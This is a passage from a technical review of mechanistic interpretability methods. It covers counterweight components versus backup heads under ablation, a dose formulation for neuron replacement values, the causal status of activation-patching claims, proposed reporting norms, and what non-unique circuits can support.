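In self-repair, other components change in ways that partly compensate for an ablation, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. This makes conclusions about which components belong to a circuit unstable, because a component's measured importance depends on which others are still intact. Earlier researchers usually found the compensating components by ablating one component and looking for changes in others, which can suggest that the model activates backups in response to the ablation.

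In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler explanation for much of this. Some components, which they call counterweights, already push against another component in the intact model. Removing the other component's signal also removes what causes the push.

They tested this on models that judge whether a statement is true. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers paired each statement with a version of opposite truth value and expressed every replacement value $v$ for such a neuron as a dose:

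$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner. In the following example with invented activations, the same ablation produces different doses for different statements.

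| Replacement value | Activation 3, partner 1 | Activation 3, partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 1 | 1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean of 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Zero | −2 | −5 |

Zero ablation here pushes the neuron well past the value it takes on the opposite statement, so other components may be responding to a strong false signal rather than to the signal's absence.

If a later component is a counterweight, its contribution to the right answer should change along a straight line:

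$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0.$$

If the component's own contribution is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1, it contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 1.5 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, although it looks like a backup switching on. A real backup's contribution would stay constant until the signal fell far enough to switch it on.

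Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

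This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components within that range of doses. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and zero ablation often falls in that range. The researchers selected directions whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The main task was a single true-or-false judgement. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit, so other forms of self-repair may also exist.

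In circuit discovery, a component that constantly opposes another causes the same error as a backup component. In both cases, ablating a single component understates that component's importance. But the opposing component should be easier to find, because its opposition can be measured before anything is removed.

### What a patching effect identifies

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Association is about whether two things occur together, which a probe measures. Intervention is about what happens on average if we change something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

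If activation patching on the components $S$ changes the output over a set of prompts, then we can control the output on such prompts by intervening on $S$. It doesn't follow that the model needs $S$, or that no other components would work. *Position* calls such an $S$ a sufficient handle, where "sufficient" means enough to change the output. This is weaker than saying that $S$ can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model removed.

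Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the counterfactual claim that, without $S$, the output on a given prompt would have been different. Such claims are hard to test in most sciences because nobody can rerun the same event, but we can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with $S$ ablated. The result can depend on whether we use zero, mean or resample ablation, because "without $S$" has no single meaning.

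Successful patches on $S$, however many, cannot show that a circuit is unique. We would have to rule out all the alternatives within a stated class of circuits, which Méloux and colleagues could do for XOR but nobody can do for a language model. A failed search for alternatives, like the null results of Shi and colleagues, is weaker evidence when the test is less sensitive.

### Proposed reporting rules

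Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (a separate paper), want mechanistic interpretability to adopt a norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that would justify it. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause
- list its assumptions
- test or stress at least one of them
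- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

Activation patching relies on assumptions, including that the chosen components cover all the relevant causal paths, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

The proposal rests on two small audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five presented a score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. In the second, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. They recorded no such section, but they could not have seen one in the main text. They also agreed poorly about partial disclosure (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu chose the first sample deliberately and don't claim to measure how common the problem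 is.

In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports, depending on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

Other proposals involve additional experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the edges that most of the searches find, and testing each circuit on the other conditions. They also recommend keeping only the selected edges during evaluation, because the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Yavuz suggests reporting a control that uses activations from other questions, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the model's original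 lead for the right answer.

Mahale proposes that analysts declare all the settings they consider defensible and accept a statement only if most of those settings lead to it. The loosest tolerance would require 80% of settings to lead to the same statement, and Mahale found 41%. This rule measures stability, so it would not catch a systematic error shared by every setting.

Listing assumptions takes only a page, but repeating a search can take a lot of compute. The 75 circuits in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours. For a large model, researchers may have enough compute to repeat a search only three times.

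### What a non-unique circuit can support

A claim that holds for every circuit that passes the tests doesn't require a unique circuit. Joshi and colleagues express this with equivalence classes, which are groups of hypotheses that we can't tell apart using the available evidence. We can still establish whatever all the hypotheses in a class have in common.

In the Pythia study, for example, circuits often shared less than half of their edges, so a claim about one exact list of edges would be unsound. But heads that attend to the previous token were more common in the shared core than elsewhere, and in the 1.4-billion-parameter model the core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. The claim that the model copies using previous-token and induction heads is therefore much safer than a claim about any particular edge. Mahale's statements about early and late layers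 are also unreliable, because they change from one circuit to the next.

How much we need to know also depends on what we want to do. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require only the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires separating one element from the others. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour can be useful even if it isn't the only one. For example, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion in different ways and give identical predictions.

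Two circuits that give the same outputs on every test prompt can still differ on other prompts, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. Some uses also require knowing about alternative circuits. For example, if an engineer disables one circuit to stop a harmful behaviour, another may still produce it, so the engineer has to test the behaviour itself after the change.
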